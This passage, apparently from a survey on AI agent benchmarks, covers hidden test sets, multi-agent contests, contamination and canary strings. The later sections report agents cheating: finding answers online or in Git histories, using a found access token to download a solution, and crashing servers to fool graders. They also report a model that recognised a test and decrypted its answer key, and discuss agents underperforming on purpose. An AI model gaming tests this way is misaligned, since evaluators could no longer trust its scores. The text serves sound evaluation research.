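Agent tests usually have far fewer tasks than these contests had examples. Bertran and colleagues prove a bound on the error when an evaluator reveals only whether each submission is an improvement. After 50 submissions and seven improvements on 5,000 examples, the error is at most 4.7 percentage points, with 95% confidence. For 100 tasks, the same formula gives a bound of 33 points, which is too weak to be useful.

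Long agent runs are expensive, which limits how often developers can submit but also discourages evaluators from adding tasks or repeating runs. If an agent's results vary from run to run, its developer can submit the same agent several times and report the best score.

Evaluators of agents may also return much more than a score. A score out of 100 carries less than 7 bits of information, while a list of passes and failures on 100 tasks can carry up to 100 bits. On the yes-or-no test, marks for each question would reveal every answer after one submission. A failed coding task shows the developer where to work, although it does not reveal the solution. A transcript can contain the task itself.

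*Do Agent Optimizers Compound?* (2026) provides some direct evidence from agents. It used tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.0 to study programs that automatically improve an agent's scaffold. One of them, GEPA, made strong gains on the first group of tasks, but the gains carried over weakly or turned into losses when the researchers added new tasks. Such programs can try many changes without a person thinking of each one, so they make adaptive overfitting easier even when nobody intends to cheat.

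### Tasks sent to the developer's computers

The Ladder and Thresholdout cannot protect a test if the developer receives the tasks directly, as happens with any model tested through its developer's API. An agent test reveals more than the task text, because the scaffold also sends the developer's computers the contents of each file the model opens and the output of each command it runs. The answer key and the grader can stay on the evaluator's computers, but the developer could still solve the tasks or train on similar ones.

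When a model runs on its developer's computers, only the developer can ensure that nobody stores the test tasks or uses them for training, so the set is at best semi-private even if the evaluator keeps it secret. The evaluator can avoid this risk by running the model on its own computers, but this requires a copy of the model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves.

According to Singh and colleagues, companies that serve their own models through an API can record every prompt that Chatbot Arena sends to those models. Developers whose models run on someone else's computers often have to rely on public data or ask Arena for 20% of the data involving their models. They estimate that OpenAI and Google each received about a fifth of all the test data. When the researchers submitted three variants of their own instead of one, the share of prompts they collected rose from 5.9%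 to 19.4%.

They also measured how much such data could help a model. As they raised the share of Arena data in a model's training material from zero to 70%, its win rate on ArenaHard, a related test, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Arena objects that ArenaHard consists of 500 fixed prompts with an AI judge, so the result does not show how much a model would gain with Arena's human voters. Even so, the experiment suggests that training on old prompts can help a model with similar new ones. A fixed private set is more vulnerable to this effect, because a company's next model will face exactly the same tasks.

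Truong and colleagues report that Scale AI, which sells training data and runs its own private leaderboards, tries to prevent this by excluding models that may already have been exposed to its prompts through an API. An evaluator who applied this rule strictly would need new tasks whenever a company whose model had already been tested released another one.

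## Competitions that hid their test environments

Since 2019, several competitions for AI agents have used a version of Whiteson and colleagues' secret methodology. Early competitions hid tasks or worlds from single agents, while later ones hid the other players.

### Hidden tasks for single agents

Researchers who study animal intelligence often count only an animal's first attempt at a new task, since an animal that has practised may succeed by repeating learned movements. The organisers of the 2019 Animal-AI Olympics wanted the same safeguard for AI agents. *The Animal-AI Testbed and Competition* (Crosby, Beyret and colleagues, 2020) describes 300 hidden tasks, each in three slightly different variants, in which an agent has to find food in a small simulated arena. Entrants had the full simulator and could build any practice arena, but knew little about the test. When they submitted an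 agent, the server returned only the number of tests the agent had passed, so they learned very little about any single task.

Sixty teams competed for four months. The best result in the maze category was 88.4% of tests passed, but a simple hand-coded program that steers towards food-coloured pixels passed 72.5%. On tasks that require an agent to remember food that has gone out of sight, the best result was 25.6%, and on tool use it was 9.5%. Each task had three variants, which helped to separate skill from luck. Outside the introductory tasks and the mazes, even the best agents did not reliably solve all three. After the contest, the organisers put every task online for anyone to play.

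The Obstacle Tower Challenge, which the games company Unity ran in the same year, hid less. Entrants practised on 100 computer-generated towers, and Unity tested their agents on five new towers built by the same rules. Unity also withheld the game's source code until the contest ended, so that nobody could reverse-engineer the task or the evaluation. In unseen towers, Unity's own agents had climbed about 3 floors on average, and people with no video game experience had climbed about 15. The winner, chosen from nearly 3,000 submissions, averaged 19.4 floors.

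That result shows the winning agent could handle new towers from a familiar generator. Unity had also tested its own agents on new towers in a visual style they had never seen, but they did so badly that it left this harder test out of the contest.

### Familiar worlds with unfamiliar players

Melting Pot, the multi-agent test suite that DeepMind researchers introduced in 2021, tests agents in a familiar environment (the "substrate") with unfamiliar co-players (the "background population"). Leibo and colleagues chose this approach partly to save labour. Building a new test environment for a single agent is like designing a new computer game, but researchers can make a new multi-agent test from an existing game by training a few co-players to behave differently.

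In Allelopathic Harvest, one of the substrates, an agent's best strategy depends on its co-players. Sixteen players pick and replant berries of three colours. A player earns 2 points for a berry of its favourite colour and 1 point for any other, and berries ripen three times as fast when the whole field is one colour as when the colours are equally common. In one test scenario, four focal agents that prefer red join twelve background agents that plant green, so they have to accept a mostly green field. In another, the background agents plant red. The field and rules are the same in both scenarios, but the best colour for the focal agents to plant is different.

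*Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) enlarged the suite to over 50 substrates and over 250 scenarios. A scenario is in resident mode if the focal agents outnumber the background agents, and in visitor mode if the background agents outnumber the focal agents. Testing both modes exposes strategies that work only when few players use them. In a substrate called Clean Up, apples stop growing unless somebody cleans the river. An agent that only eats will do well as a visitor among cleaners, but if all the residents only eat, they run out of apples.

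The main score is the focal per-capita return, which is the average reward of the agents under test. Suppose a substrate M has N seats, and let cᵢ be 1 if seat i holds a focal agent and 0 if it holds a background agent. The evaluator draws the m focal agents at random from the focal population f, and the rest from the background population g. If Rᵢ is the total reward of the player in seat i, the score is

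R̄(f | M, c, g) = (1/m) × Σᵢ cᵢ E[Rᵢ],

where the sum covers all N seats and E stands for the expected value. Since cᵢ is 0 for background agents, their rewards do not count.

Suppose a game has three focal and five background agents. If they all cooperate and earn 8 points each, the focal score is 8 and the group's total is 64. If the focal agents turn against the background agents and earn 10 points each while the background agents earn 2 each, the focal score rises to 10 but the group's total falls to 40.

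Agapiou and colleagues left the other players out because some substrates are zero-sum contests, where the total reward of all players is always zero and so cannot measure anything. Both they and Leibo and colleagues proposed the background agents' average reward as a secondary measure, because harm to those agents may indicate how the focal agents would affect people.

### Putting the scores on a common scale

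Rewards in different scenarios are on different scales, so Agapiou and colleagues convert them. The worst agent in a scenario gets 0, the best gets 1, and the others fall in between in proportion. The researchers intended the worst agent to be one that acts at random and the best to be an "exploiter", an agent deliberately trained for a billion steps on the test scenario itself. If the random agent earns 10 points, the exploiter 50 and an ordinary agent 40, the ordinary agent scores (40 − 10)/(50 − 10) = 0.75.

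The exploiter was an unreliable upper limit. In about a dozen scenarios, it did no better than the random agent despite unlimited access to the test, often because the background agents made the task too hard for a beginner to learn. An ordinary agent's normalised score then looks misleadingly high, so a score near 1 does not always mean that an agent is good. In one cooking scenario, the random agent even beat all the others because it stayed out of the way of the competent background cooks.

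The suite's test scenarios are public, so anyone can download the background agents and train against them. Agapiou and colleagues forbid this but allow any other training method, and they rely on researchers to follow the rule. That may be enough for researchers who compare methods in good faith, but a contest with prize money needed scenarios that entrants could not download.

### The 2023 contest

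*Melting Pot Contest* (Trivedi, Khan and colleagues, 2024) reports on the competition that used the suite in 2023. The competition attracted over 600 participants, who had to submit agents for four substrates: Allelopathic Harvest, Clean Up, a version of the prisoner's dilemma, and Territory: Rooms, in which nine players claim walls and can eliminate one another. The organisers made 51 new scenarios for these substrates and gave entrants access in stages.

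| | Development | Practice | Final |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenarios | 22 public | 12 of the 51 hidden ones | All 51 hidden ones |
| What entrants could do | See the background agents' code; submit twice a day | See their scores and revise their agents for ten days | Choose up to three earlier submissions |
| Runs of each scenario | 4 | 20 | 80 |
| Teams | 73 | 23 | 23 |
| Teams above the best baseline | 8 | 8 | 8 |

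The share of teams that beat the best baseline rose from 11% in the first phase to 35% in the other two, but 50 teams had left by then, so the increase does not mean that agents did better on hidden scenarios. Entrants had also already received scores on 12 of the final's 51 scenarios and could have adjusted their agents accordingly. The organisers counted each team's best result out of three, which favours lucky submissions, although 80 runs of each scenario left little room for luck.

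The organisers created the hidden scenarios by varying the public ones. According to the *Appendix for the Melting Pot Contest 2023 Report*, they changed details such as the number of focal agents and the mixture of background characters. The public prisoner's dilemma scenarios, for example, included agents that stop cooperating after another player betrays them once, and others that stop after a second betrayal. An entrant who had studied these had a good idea of what the hidden scenarios might contain.

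### How agents overfitted to a hidden test

The winning team did not use machine learning. It wrote a separate set of rules for each substrate, watched how the agents did, and corrected the rules by hand. The four games were simple enough for this to work, and Trivedi and colleagues think that trained agents might have had the advantage in more complicated games.

The winner's agents only needed to know which players were not their teammates, not who those players were. In Territory: Rooms, each focal agent began by turning and firing its claiming beam in a fixed pattern. It treated any neighbour that did not do the same as a background agent, and attacked that neighbour when it came within reach. As a second check, two focal agents meeting for the first time signalled by firing the beam at each other.

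In Clean Up, the winner's agents lined up along the west wall. At step 35, the two nearest the water became cleaners and the others became harvesters. Melting Pot's random draw of agents is meant to stop developers from assigning fixed jobs in advance, but these agents got around it by dividing the work by where they stood.

Other teams had similar ideas. The team "rookie", the runner-up in the appendix's list of submissions, planned for its berry pickers to turn blue, an unpopular colour, so that they would recognise one another. But the team had mixed up the codes for red and blue, noticed only on the last day, and did poorly in that substrate.

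Teams with high focal returns often left the background agents with low ones, which the organisers had not expected. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Melting Pot Contest 2023* (2023), the page that announced the competition, describes its scenarios as ones in which agents must cooperate to earn a high return. In one recorded game, two focal agents killed the only background agent and then shared its territory. In a Clean Up scenario whose background agents would clean if they saw someone else cleaning, the focal agents started cleaning, waited for the others to join in, and went off to eat apples.

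Keeping the background population secret could not prevent any of this, because the weaknesses were in the substrate and the scoring rule, which entrants knew. The scoring rule treated focal and background agents differently. A strategy of helping teammates and attacking everyone else works with many unfamiliar co-players, so in that sense it generalised well, but it was overfitted to the scoring rule.

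Averaging scores across substrates also allowed a team to win despite doing badly on some of them. For example, a team that scores 2.0 on two substrates and 0.4 on the other two fails half of the test, but its average of 1.2 beats a team that scores 1.1 on all four. The top two teams in the contest had excellent results in a few substrates and very poor ones in others.

Trivedi and colleagues drew three lessons:

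- Hand-coded agents overfitted to the focal score more than trained agents did. The organisers had assumed that trained agents would not exploit the difference between focal and background players, and had not considered hand-coded ones.
- Ranking teams on each substrate separately would have stopped them from winning on the strength of a few. The final scenarios were also more like the public ones than the organisers had intended, and should have been more varied.
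- Several measures of social welfare would have discouraged antisocial behaviour better than the focal return alone.

Only the call for more varied scenarios concerns what the organisers hid. The other changes are to the scoring and would not have required hiding anything more. The most direct would have been to include the background agents' returns in the ranking, as the Melting Pot paper had suggested two years earlier for practical applications.

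### What the released scores showed later

The organisers released the scores from the final, which allowed a more detailed analysis in *Beyond the high score* (Tešić, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), co-written by several of the organisers. The paper used labels that the organisers had given each of the 51 scenarios to record which forms of cooperation it required, such as reciprocity or following a convention.

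Their statistical model estimates the probability that a submission has each ability, as well as a "base chance", which describes how well the submission does when a scenario does not require those abilities. For example, if a submission scores well in most scenarios but badly whenever reciprocity is required, the model gives it a high base chance and a low probability of being able to reciprocate.

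The higher-scoring submissions had clearly higher base chances, so they did especially well where cooperation was not needed. Some lower-scoring submissions were better at reciprocating and following conventions. Several trained agents had base chances as high as the hand-coded ones, which suggests the problem was not limited to the winner. Tešić and colleagues think it plausible that the leading teams gained much of their advantage from scenarios that did not reward cooperation.

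Problems with the labels limit this conclusion. Three of the 16 labels always appeared together, as did another two, so the abilities they stand for cannot be separated in the data. Only seven of the 13 distinct patterns that remained went with lower scores. Scenarios with the other six were no harder, although those labels were supposed to mark a demand for cooperation. Some labels also applied to very few scenarios, and the model predicted scores too poorly to be useful for several submissions.

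### Concordia and the veil of ignorance

Many of the same organisers ran a successor in 2024 for agents built on language models. It used Concordia, a program that simulates social situations in text. An agent writes the action it will attempt, and a language model acting as "game master" decides what happens. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) describes the contest's five substrates. Merchants haggle over fruit, friends choose a pub, workers decide whether to strike, two villages negotiate an alliance against raiders, and contestants on a reality show play short games such as the prisoner's dilemma.

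Entrants submitted only a scaffold. The organisers ran every scaffold on the same model, Google's 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2, so that no team could win by paying for a stronger one. As a result, they also didn't need to send the hidden scenarios to an outside company's model.

The organisers called their approach a "veil of ignorance", after the philosopher John Rawls's idea that people should choose the rules of a society without knowing their own position in it. Entrants had to design an agent without knowing the situation or the other players it would face, but they knew how the organisers would measure cooperation and could practise on public scenarios from the same five substrates. For the final evaluation, the organisers changed the time and place of each story, the number of players and the background agents. A good result is evidence that an agent can handle new partners and settings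 in five familiar kinds of problem.

The competition had 197 participants, and 25 teams submitted a final agent. The organisers tested these agents on 14 held-out scenarios. The average score was 0.426, on a scale from 0 (the lowest score theoretically possible) to 1 (the highest). Agents did worse when a scenario required persuasion, negotiation, coordination, following conventions or discouraging antisocial behaviour, each of which lowered the expected score by 10 to 20 percentage points. Gemma 2 was a small model even in 2024, so these scores are weak evidence of what current agents can do.

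Reports differ on how many entries were better than the organisers' own agents. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Concordia Contest* counts 15 that beat the highest baseline, and 15 do rank above the paper's "rational agent" baseline. But Smith and colleagues found that only five were better by a statistically significant margin.

Several participants reported that their agents had scored much higher in development than in the final evaluation. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that this may be a sign of overfitting to the public scenarios, but they give no figures for the drop. There are at least two other possible causes. The final may have been harder, because some of its scenarios included background agents that would not cooperate, while the development scenarios had only cooperative ones. Participants also complained that the organisers had changed the evaluation model during the contest,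 which disrupted their earlier comparisons.

A few entrants again built agents that tried to detect copies of themselves. Sherlock, which looked for potential allies and switched strategy depending on whether it found any, finished 23rd of 26. Another agent, which had a "clone-detection mechanism" for cooperating with identical agents, finished 20th. Detecting copies had worked well in Melting Pot but gave these agents no visible advantage here, perhaps because a 9-billion-parameter model carries out such plans less reliably than hand-written code.

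### Rivals as test material

After the first round, the organisers put the five best entries and the rational agent into cross-play, in which agents by different developers play with one another. This round decided the winner and changed the order considerably, as the Elo ratings show. Elo, the chess rating system, raises an agent's rating when it outperforms others and lowers it when it does worse.

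| Agent | Held-out scenarios (rank of 26) | Cross-play (rank of 6) |
|---|---|---|
| taehun_cgcal | 1564 (4th) | 1561 (1st) |
| fluffyagent_v16 | 1577 (2nd) | 1538 (2nd) |
| loss_aversion_agent | 1562 (5th) | 1533 (3rd) |
| super_agent | 1566 (3rd) | 1476 (4th) |
| rational_agent (baseline) | 1477 (16th) | 1459 (5th) |
| Megamind | 1588 (1st) | 1433 (6th) |

Megamind led the first round and came last in the second, behind a baseline that it had beaten easily. In the first round it was only 24 Elo points ahead of taehun_cgcal, which corresponds to winning about 53% of direct comparisons. In cross-play, taehun_cgcal was 128 points ahead, which corresponds to winning about 68%.

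Elo ratings can be noisy, so Smith and colleagues recalculated the rankings with several voting methods. In the first round, taehun_cgcal ranked anywhere from 2nd to 13th depending on the method, while Megamind was always first or second. In cross-play, all the methods put taehun_cgcal first. Megamind moved up to fourth under the voting methods, still below its first-round position. Changing partners therefore affected the rankings under every method. According to their developers, Megamind chooses a personality to counter its opponents, while taehun_cgcal looks for common ground but also considers its own profit. That may explain why taehun_cgcal did better among strong rivals, but one tournament is not enough evidence to be sure.

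Rivals' agents are an unusual kind of hidden test material because their final versions do not exist until the deadline, so nobody can publish them beforehand. An organiser who writes a background population, by contrast, could publish, leak or reuse it. Rivals' agents also give each new contest a fresh set of opponents without extra work for the organisers.

Entrants can still try to guess what their rivals will do. In the Concordia contest, entrants watched the public leaderboard and tried to guess the leaders' tactics from their agents' names, so a few teams chose misleading names. The rules also barred anyone from contributing to more than one team. Without such a rule, an entrant could submit a second agent solely to help the first.

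When agents are tested against rivals, their scores depend on the opponents as well as on the agents themselves. One example is MCTF 2026, a capture-the-flag contest for teams of three simulated boats. According to *Beyond Static Evaluation* (2026), the platform runs each submission against all opponents and ranks it by the total number of flags it captures, not by games won. Suppose agent X beats each of ten opponents 1–0, while agent Y beats weak opponents 5–0 and loses to strong ones 0–1. If four of the ten are weak, Y outranks X by 20 captures to 10. If only one is weak, X outranks Y by 10 to 5.

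Opponents' mistakes can distort a ranking too. *MINDGAMES* (2026) reports on a 2025 competition in which 76 teams submitted 944 language-model agents for four games of strategy and deception. Entrants could revise their agents during an open first stage. For the final, the organisers froze the submissions and reset all ratings, so nobody could carry over an advantage from earlier opponents. The results were fairly easy to interpret in two of the games. But in Secret Mafia, where six players try to identify the secret killers among them, a few agents made so many invalid moves that a high rank could reflect surviving other players' errors as much as skill at the game.

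The effect of unfamiliar partners may also depend on how the agents are built. Agents that learn a game from scratch by playing with copies of themselves can overfit to one another's habits. In Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own, such agents do much worse with strangers than with copies. *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (2026) tried the same comparison with two language models. Teams of only Grok 3 Mini averaged 14.9 points out of 25, and teams of only o4-mini averaged 11.3. Teams with one Grok 3 Mini and up to four o4-mini players scored between the two. Language models may play better with strangers because they have learned similar conventions from human text. This evidence is preliminary. It comes from one pair of models in one game, and the players all had the same goal, unlike those in Melting Pot and Concordia.

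Human players are even harder to prepare for. In August 2026, agents in the GLEE Competition (2026) bargained, negotiated and persuaded in live games. Their partners included people as well as other entrants' agents, according to the call for participation, *GLEE Competition at IAB@NeurIPS 2026* (2026). The organisers also entered some models of their own, which cannot win but appear in the standings to give readers a fixed comparison for the entrants. The standings rank each account by its best agent, however, so an entrant with several agents has more chances of a lucky result.

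After a contest ends, the organisers can keep the submitted agents and let others play against them. Smith and colleagues released the Concordia entries and scenarios, so anyone with the same language model can rerun the evaluation. The *MINDGAMES* organisers assembled a fixed group of highly ranked agents that made few errors, with a set schedule of games for testing new agents. Researchers can now compare agents under the same conditions without waiting for another contest, but developers can also practise against these opponents before reporting a score.

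## How a published environment reaches the agent being tested

A developer may deliberately practise on a published environment, but the environment can also reach a model by accident. Models learn from text collected across the internet, and agents can often search the internet while they work.

In *Benchmark Contamination*, Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026) sort answer leaks into five types by the defences that fail to stop them. They conclude that a private test set stops only one type, in which the test items themselves enter the training data. If a private medical genetics test is built from published case reports, for example, a model may still have learned the answers from those reports.

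### Training data

In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and advised other developers to do the same. OpenAI had released this set of 500 SWE-bench problems in 2024, after software engineers checked 1,699 problems for faults. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to the models or the test.

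One sign of contamination was that GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. The hidden tests for one of these tasks require a new setting, "edit_only", which the task text does not explicitly ask for. The model's written reasoning included this setting and correctly dated its addition to around Django 4.1.

OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models about every problem in the set: a chat version of GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. GPT-5 knew the correct patch and had 15 turns to draw details out of the other model, changing its approach after each reply. Another model rated how much each reply revealed, and OpenAI also checked that GPT-5 had not given the answer away. All three models remembered some of the tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment word for word, and Gemini 3 Flash reproduced details of one task and its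 fix from the task's ID alone. OpenAI published examples but not the share of tasks that each model remembered, so the experiment doesn't show how much contamination raised the scores.

The tests themselves were also faulty. OpenAI audited 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, with at least six engineers reviewing each one. They found serious faults in 59.4%:

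- In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests were too narrow and rejected correct solutions. One test loads a function called "get_annotation", a name that appears nowhere in the task text, so a repair that uses any other name fails.
- In 18.8%, the tests were too wide and checked for things the task text does not mention. One task describes a single fault in SymPy, a mathematics library, but its tests come from a fix for three faults and check all three.
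- The other 5.1% had various other problems.

About 82 problems, or 16.4% of the full set, are faulty. An agent that solved every other problem and none of these would score 83.6%, so a leading score of 80.9% left little room for legitimate improvement. This ceiling is approximate, since some of the 82 are extremely difficult rather than impossible, and the problems OpenAI did not audit may also have faults.

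An agent that remembers the original fixes can still pass such tests, so a higher score among the top-ranked agents could reflect better memory rather than better programming.

OpenAI now recommends the public part of SWE-Bench Pro. It found contamination there too, but the cases were much rarer and milder, and no model reproduced a complete fix. Contamination may get worse, because those problems are also public.

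### Canary strings

A canary string is a unique sequence of characters that a test's creators put in its files. Developers can search their training data for the string and remove every document that contains it. If a model can reproduce the string anyway, at least one such document probably got through. BIG-bench, a large collection of language tasks, introduced the practice in 2022. OpenAI recommends that developers filter strictly for canary strings and that test creators put their data behind a password.

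Filtering is voluntary, however. According to *reasons to care about canary strings*, an essay on the discussion site LessWrong, canary strings turned up in GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and later in Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. Google chooses to remove text that contains known test questions rather than filter for the strings. This is weaker, according to the essay, because other material that carries the string gets through. Someone with direct knowledge of Google's method replied that it is stronger, because it also catches questions that people have copied without the string. Developers would do best to use both methods, since each catches documents that the other misses.

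Neither method catches everything. Filters that look for matching text can miss a reworded question, and Angulo and colleagues cite an experiment in which training on reworded test questions raised a model with 13 billion parameters to the level of GPT-4. A canary string could not have kept the SWE-bench fixes out of training data, because they were already in the projects' public code when the benchmark appeared. Many widely used tests have no canary string. *Excess Separability* (2026) lists four: MMLU, MATH, HellaSwag and ARC (a set of science questions unrelated to the ARC Prize).

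A model can also recite a canary string without having seen any test questions, because many tests have built their own strings around the BIG-bench one and blog posts about AI testing include it. *AgentFairBench* (2026), a test of whether agents discriminate, puts the same string in its public files and its private tasks. If a model recites the string although its developer never had access to the public files, the paper concludes that the private tasks have leaked. But a developer who collects text from all over the internet can rarely rule out having collected those files. Using different strings for the public files and the private tasks would avoid this problem.

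### Practice on the test's own environments

Developers also train agents by reinforcement learning, which makes the actions in high-scoring attempts more likely. Anyone with a copy of a published environment can train an agent this way on its tasks, using its grader, without the answer key. Since the agent learns from its own attempts rather than from documents, a canary string can't reveal this kind of training.

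Practising on close copies of a test can also raise an agent's score. In *Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves*, Abdelnabi, Hicks and colleagues (2026) use the term "bench-maxxing" for training a model on the formats and environments of benchmarks. They suspect that knowing how such tests work could raise a model's score even if it has never seen the actual tasks. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) provides some evidence for this. Training on duplicates of some items in a benchmark improved results on held-out items from the same benchmark.

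Close copies of SWE-bench tasks are easy to find because the 12 projects it draws on have many other old bugs. An agent that practises on these bugs learns how the projects' developers organise code and write tests. This is environment overfitting if the test is meant to measure software repair in general.

Developers train models on tasks of this kind. *IQuest-Q1* (2026), a report on a model for command-line work, describes how the model's developers prevent cheating in their training environments. They take separate precautions for repair tasks like those in SWE-bench and for Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks that agents carry out on the command line.

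Angulo and colleagues recommend testing for this effect with altered tasks. Before scoring, the evaluator chooses changes that should not affect the difficulty, such as new names, different numbers or an irrelevant extra sentence, and then reports the scores on both versions. Suppose an agent solves 80 of 100 original tasks but only 60 of 100 altered ones. The standard error of the difference is at most about 6 percentage points, so chance is unlikely to explain a 20-point gap. However, the changes may have made the tasks harder without the evaluator noticing, so the gap does not prove that the agent practised on the originals.

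Training in a faulty environment can also teach an agent to look for faults. An agent rewarded for finding a leaked answer in training becomes more likely to search for one in a test. *Avalon-M1* (2026) reports an audit of its training environments in which 14 environment collections had to be corrected because agents could recover solutions, for instance from the files provided, the code's version history or the internet. In one hacking environment, agents probed the system around them in 23 of 146 sessions.

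### Looking up answers during the test

An agent with internet access may find the answers online while it works, even if the test appeared after its training ended. Cybench, for example, has 40 tasks from past hacking competitions. In each task, the agent has to find a secret string called a flag. Competitors often publish walkthroughs afterward. CAISI used a language model to search its old transcripts for cheating and found that GPT-5 had solved Cybench tasks with the help of online flags or walkthroughs in three runs, and o3 in one. No other model CAISI checked had succeeded this way.

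CAISI had also allowed internet access in its runs of SWE-bench Verified so that agents could install the software they needed. In two tasks, o3 used that access to read a newer version of the code that already included the bug fix.

These cases are rare. According to Hamin and Edelman, lookups led to success in at least 0.3% of the Cybench runs and 0.1% of the SWE-bench Verified runs. But these averages include models that had no such cases. Both SWE-bench cases came from o3, which had a rate of 0.4% over 498 runs, while the other four models had none. CAISI describes the two models that cheated on Cybench as more recent and more capable than the others. If more capable agents are better at finding answers online, lookups will exaggerate their lead over weaker ones. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, so current agents may have higher rates.

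Blocking the internet is the simplest defence. *sudo L7* (2026), a test of coding agents, allows connections only to the computers that run the language models. Tests of how well an agent searches the web can't block the internet. One such test, BrowseComp, asks for information that is hard to find online. For this test, Anthropic keeps a list of blocked pages and checks for what it calls "unintended solutions".

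Anthropic corrected its published BrowseComp scores in 2026 after an improved check found unintended solutions that the old one had missed. The new check found 11 of these in the run where several Claude Opus 4.6 agents worked together. Anthropic blocked the leaked answers and ran those questions again. The agents still got eight right, and the score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 also had 11 such solutions, but it got only five right in the new run, and its score fell from 82.62% to 82.07%. The leaks had helped the weaker model more, although the effect was small for both. Blocking pages prevents only the leaks that the evaluator knows about.

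Hamin and Edelman also recommend stating clearly in the task text what agents may and may not do. Angulo and colleagues do not count such instructions as a control, because they work only if the agent obeys them. Clear rules help an evaluator decide afterwards what counts as cheating, but the evaluator has to read the transcripts to check whether the agent followed them. A test's creators can't make that check in advance, because a test that is sound offline may be contaminated in a run with internet access.

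### Answers left in the environment

The answer may also be on the agent's own machine, for example in the code's version history, usually kept in Git. CAISI found runs in which Claude Opus 4 read code changes made after the bug report, but none in which it read the fix for the bug it was working on.

The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026), on two coding models, found that the official versions of all four agent benchmarks it used let agents cheat through Git histories or web searches. The models' developers removed the histories, offered their fixes to the benchmarks' maintainers, and found no significant cheating in their own runs.

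Other developers have found more. For *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open-source models, a language model reviewed 500 successful runs on a benchmark of 89 tasks. It classified 24 of them (4.8%) as cheating, all on the same ten tasks. In eight of these, the agent read the expected answer in files used to set up the task. In another, the agent accidentally deleted the data it was supposed to recover, then found an access token in the environment and used it to download the solution from the benchmark's public repository. If these 24 runs counted as failures, a score of 70% would fall to 66.6%.

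To test how well an agent could score by cheating alone, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, built one that attacked the tests and tried it on eight well-known agent benchmarks. Buntz (2026) reports in *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks* that the agent solved no tasks but scored 100% on six of the benchmarks. It also scored about 98% on GAIA, a test of general assistants, and 73% on OSWorld, a test of using a desktop computer. According to Abdelnabi and colleagues, SWE-bench and Terminal-Bench were among the benchmarks on which such attacks succeeded every time.

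*Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (2026) explains the weakness in SWE-bench. The hidden tests run in the same workspace as the agent's patch, and the evaluator trusts the results reported from there. SWE-bench restores its own test files before running them, but it doesn't remove every file the agent added, and an added file can change the reported results. The paper also introduces BenchJack, a tool that searches benchmarks for such faults.

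If an agent built to cheat scores 100%, every task was open to cheating, but the score is little evidence of how often ordinary agents cheat. *What Makes a Good Terminal-Agent Benchmark Task* (2026) cites an audit of five public benchmarks in which over 15% of tasks were open to cheating, a far smaller share than the Berkeley results might suggest. In CAISI's transcripts, agents fooled the grader in at least 0.2% of the SWE-bench Verified runs.

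CAISI found its highest rate of cheating, at least 4.8%, on CVE-Bench, where the agent must exploit a known software weakness. Some agents crashed the target server by overloading it, which produced the effect the grader checked for without using the weakness. CAISI runs its own non-public version of this benchmark, which includes some private tasks. Keeping it private did not prevent this kind of cheating, because the agents could find the gap in the grader during the test.

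Better-designed environments can block many of these shortcuts. In *sudo L7*, the agent gets no version history beyond the starting point, and the evaluator adds the grading instructions only after the agent has finished. The evaluator then stops any programs the agent left running and takes the grade directly from the grader, not from a file the agent could have changed. *IQuest-Q1* describes similar steps for training, and its developers also exclude runs from the training data if they confirm that the agent cheated.

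Abdelnabi and colleagues suggest placing canary strings in parts of the environment where an honest agent has no reason to look. If one turns up in the agent's work, the evaluator should reject the score. They also suggest giving a cheating agent a budget, such as $10,000, to attack the environment before the test. If the attack fails, the evaluator can treat the environment as secure enough. A failed attack doesn't guarantee security, but it gives some assurance when honest solutions cost much less than the attack did.

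The same paper argues that a hacking test must be more secure than the software it asks the agent to attack. If the target is a carefully checked encryption library on an ordinary Linux machine, breaking out of the test may be easier than finding a flaw in the library. The agent then gets a high score by skillfully hacking the test instead of the library.

### When the agent recognises the test

A model may also recognise an environment without knowing any of its answers. While working on BrowseComp, Claude Opus 4.6 noticed that it was being tested, identified the benchmark, and decrypted the answer key, according to OECD's *Claude Opus 4.6 Outsmarts AI Benchmark by Decrypting Answer Key* (2026), an entry in a register of AI incidents. Abdelnabi and colleagues add that agents began to suspect a test after processing roughly 30 million tokens, and then searched online for the benchmark. Encryption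 can keep answers out of ordinary text searches, but it did not stop an agent that worked out how to decrypt them.

Anthropic could correct its BrowseComp scores by blocking the leaks and running the questions again. Recognition is a more serious problem in tests of conduct, such as whether an agent deceives its user or breaks a safety rule, because an agent that recognises the test may behave better than it otherwise would.

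Suppose an agent breaks a rule in 10% of situations it believes are real, and never when it recognises a test. If it recognises half of the test scenarios, the evaluator will measure a rate of 5%. If the scenarios then become public and later versions of the agent recognise 80% of them, the measured rate will fall to 2%. A developer comparing the two results would see an improvement, although the agent is no safer in real use.

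Recognition can distort tests of ability too, if an agent deliberately does badly to appear less capable. An agent trying its best has less reason to behave differently, unless recognition helps it find the answers.

Checks for contamination do not detect evaluation awareness, which Angulo and colleagues treat separately because recognising a test does not in itself give the model any answers. Transcripts can show that a model has recognised a test if it writes about it, as GPT-5.2 did when it mentioned hidden tests, but a model may also recognise a test without mentioning it.

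Keeping the scenarios private prevents a model from learning them in training, but the model may still recognise a situation as artificial. Tasks that closely resemble real work are harder to recognise as tests, but they are also harder to score and repeat, and they can have real consequences if the agent books a flight or publishes a web page.

### Agents that look for the grader

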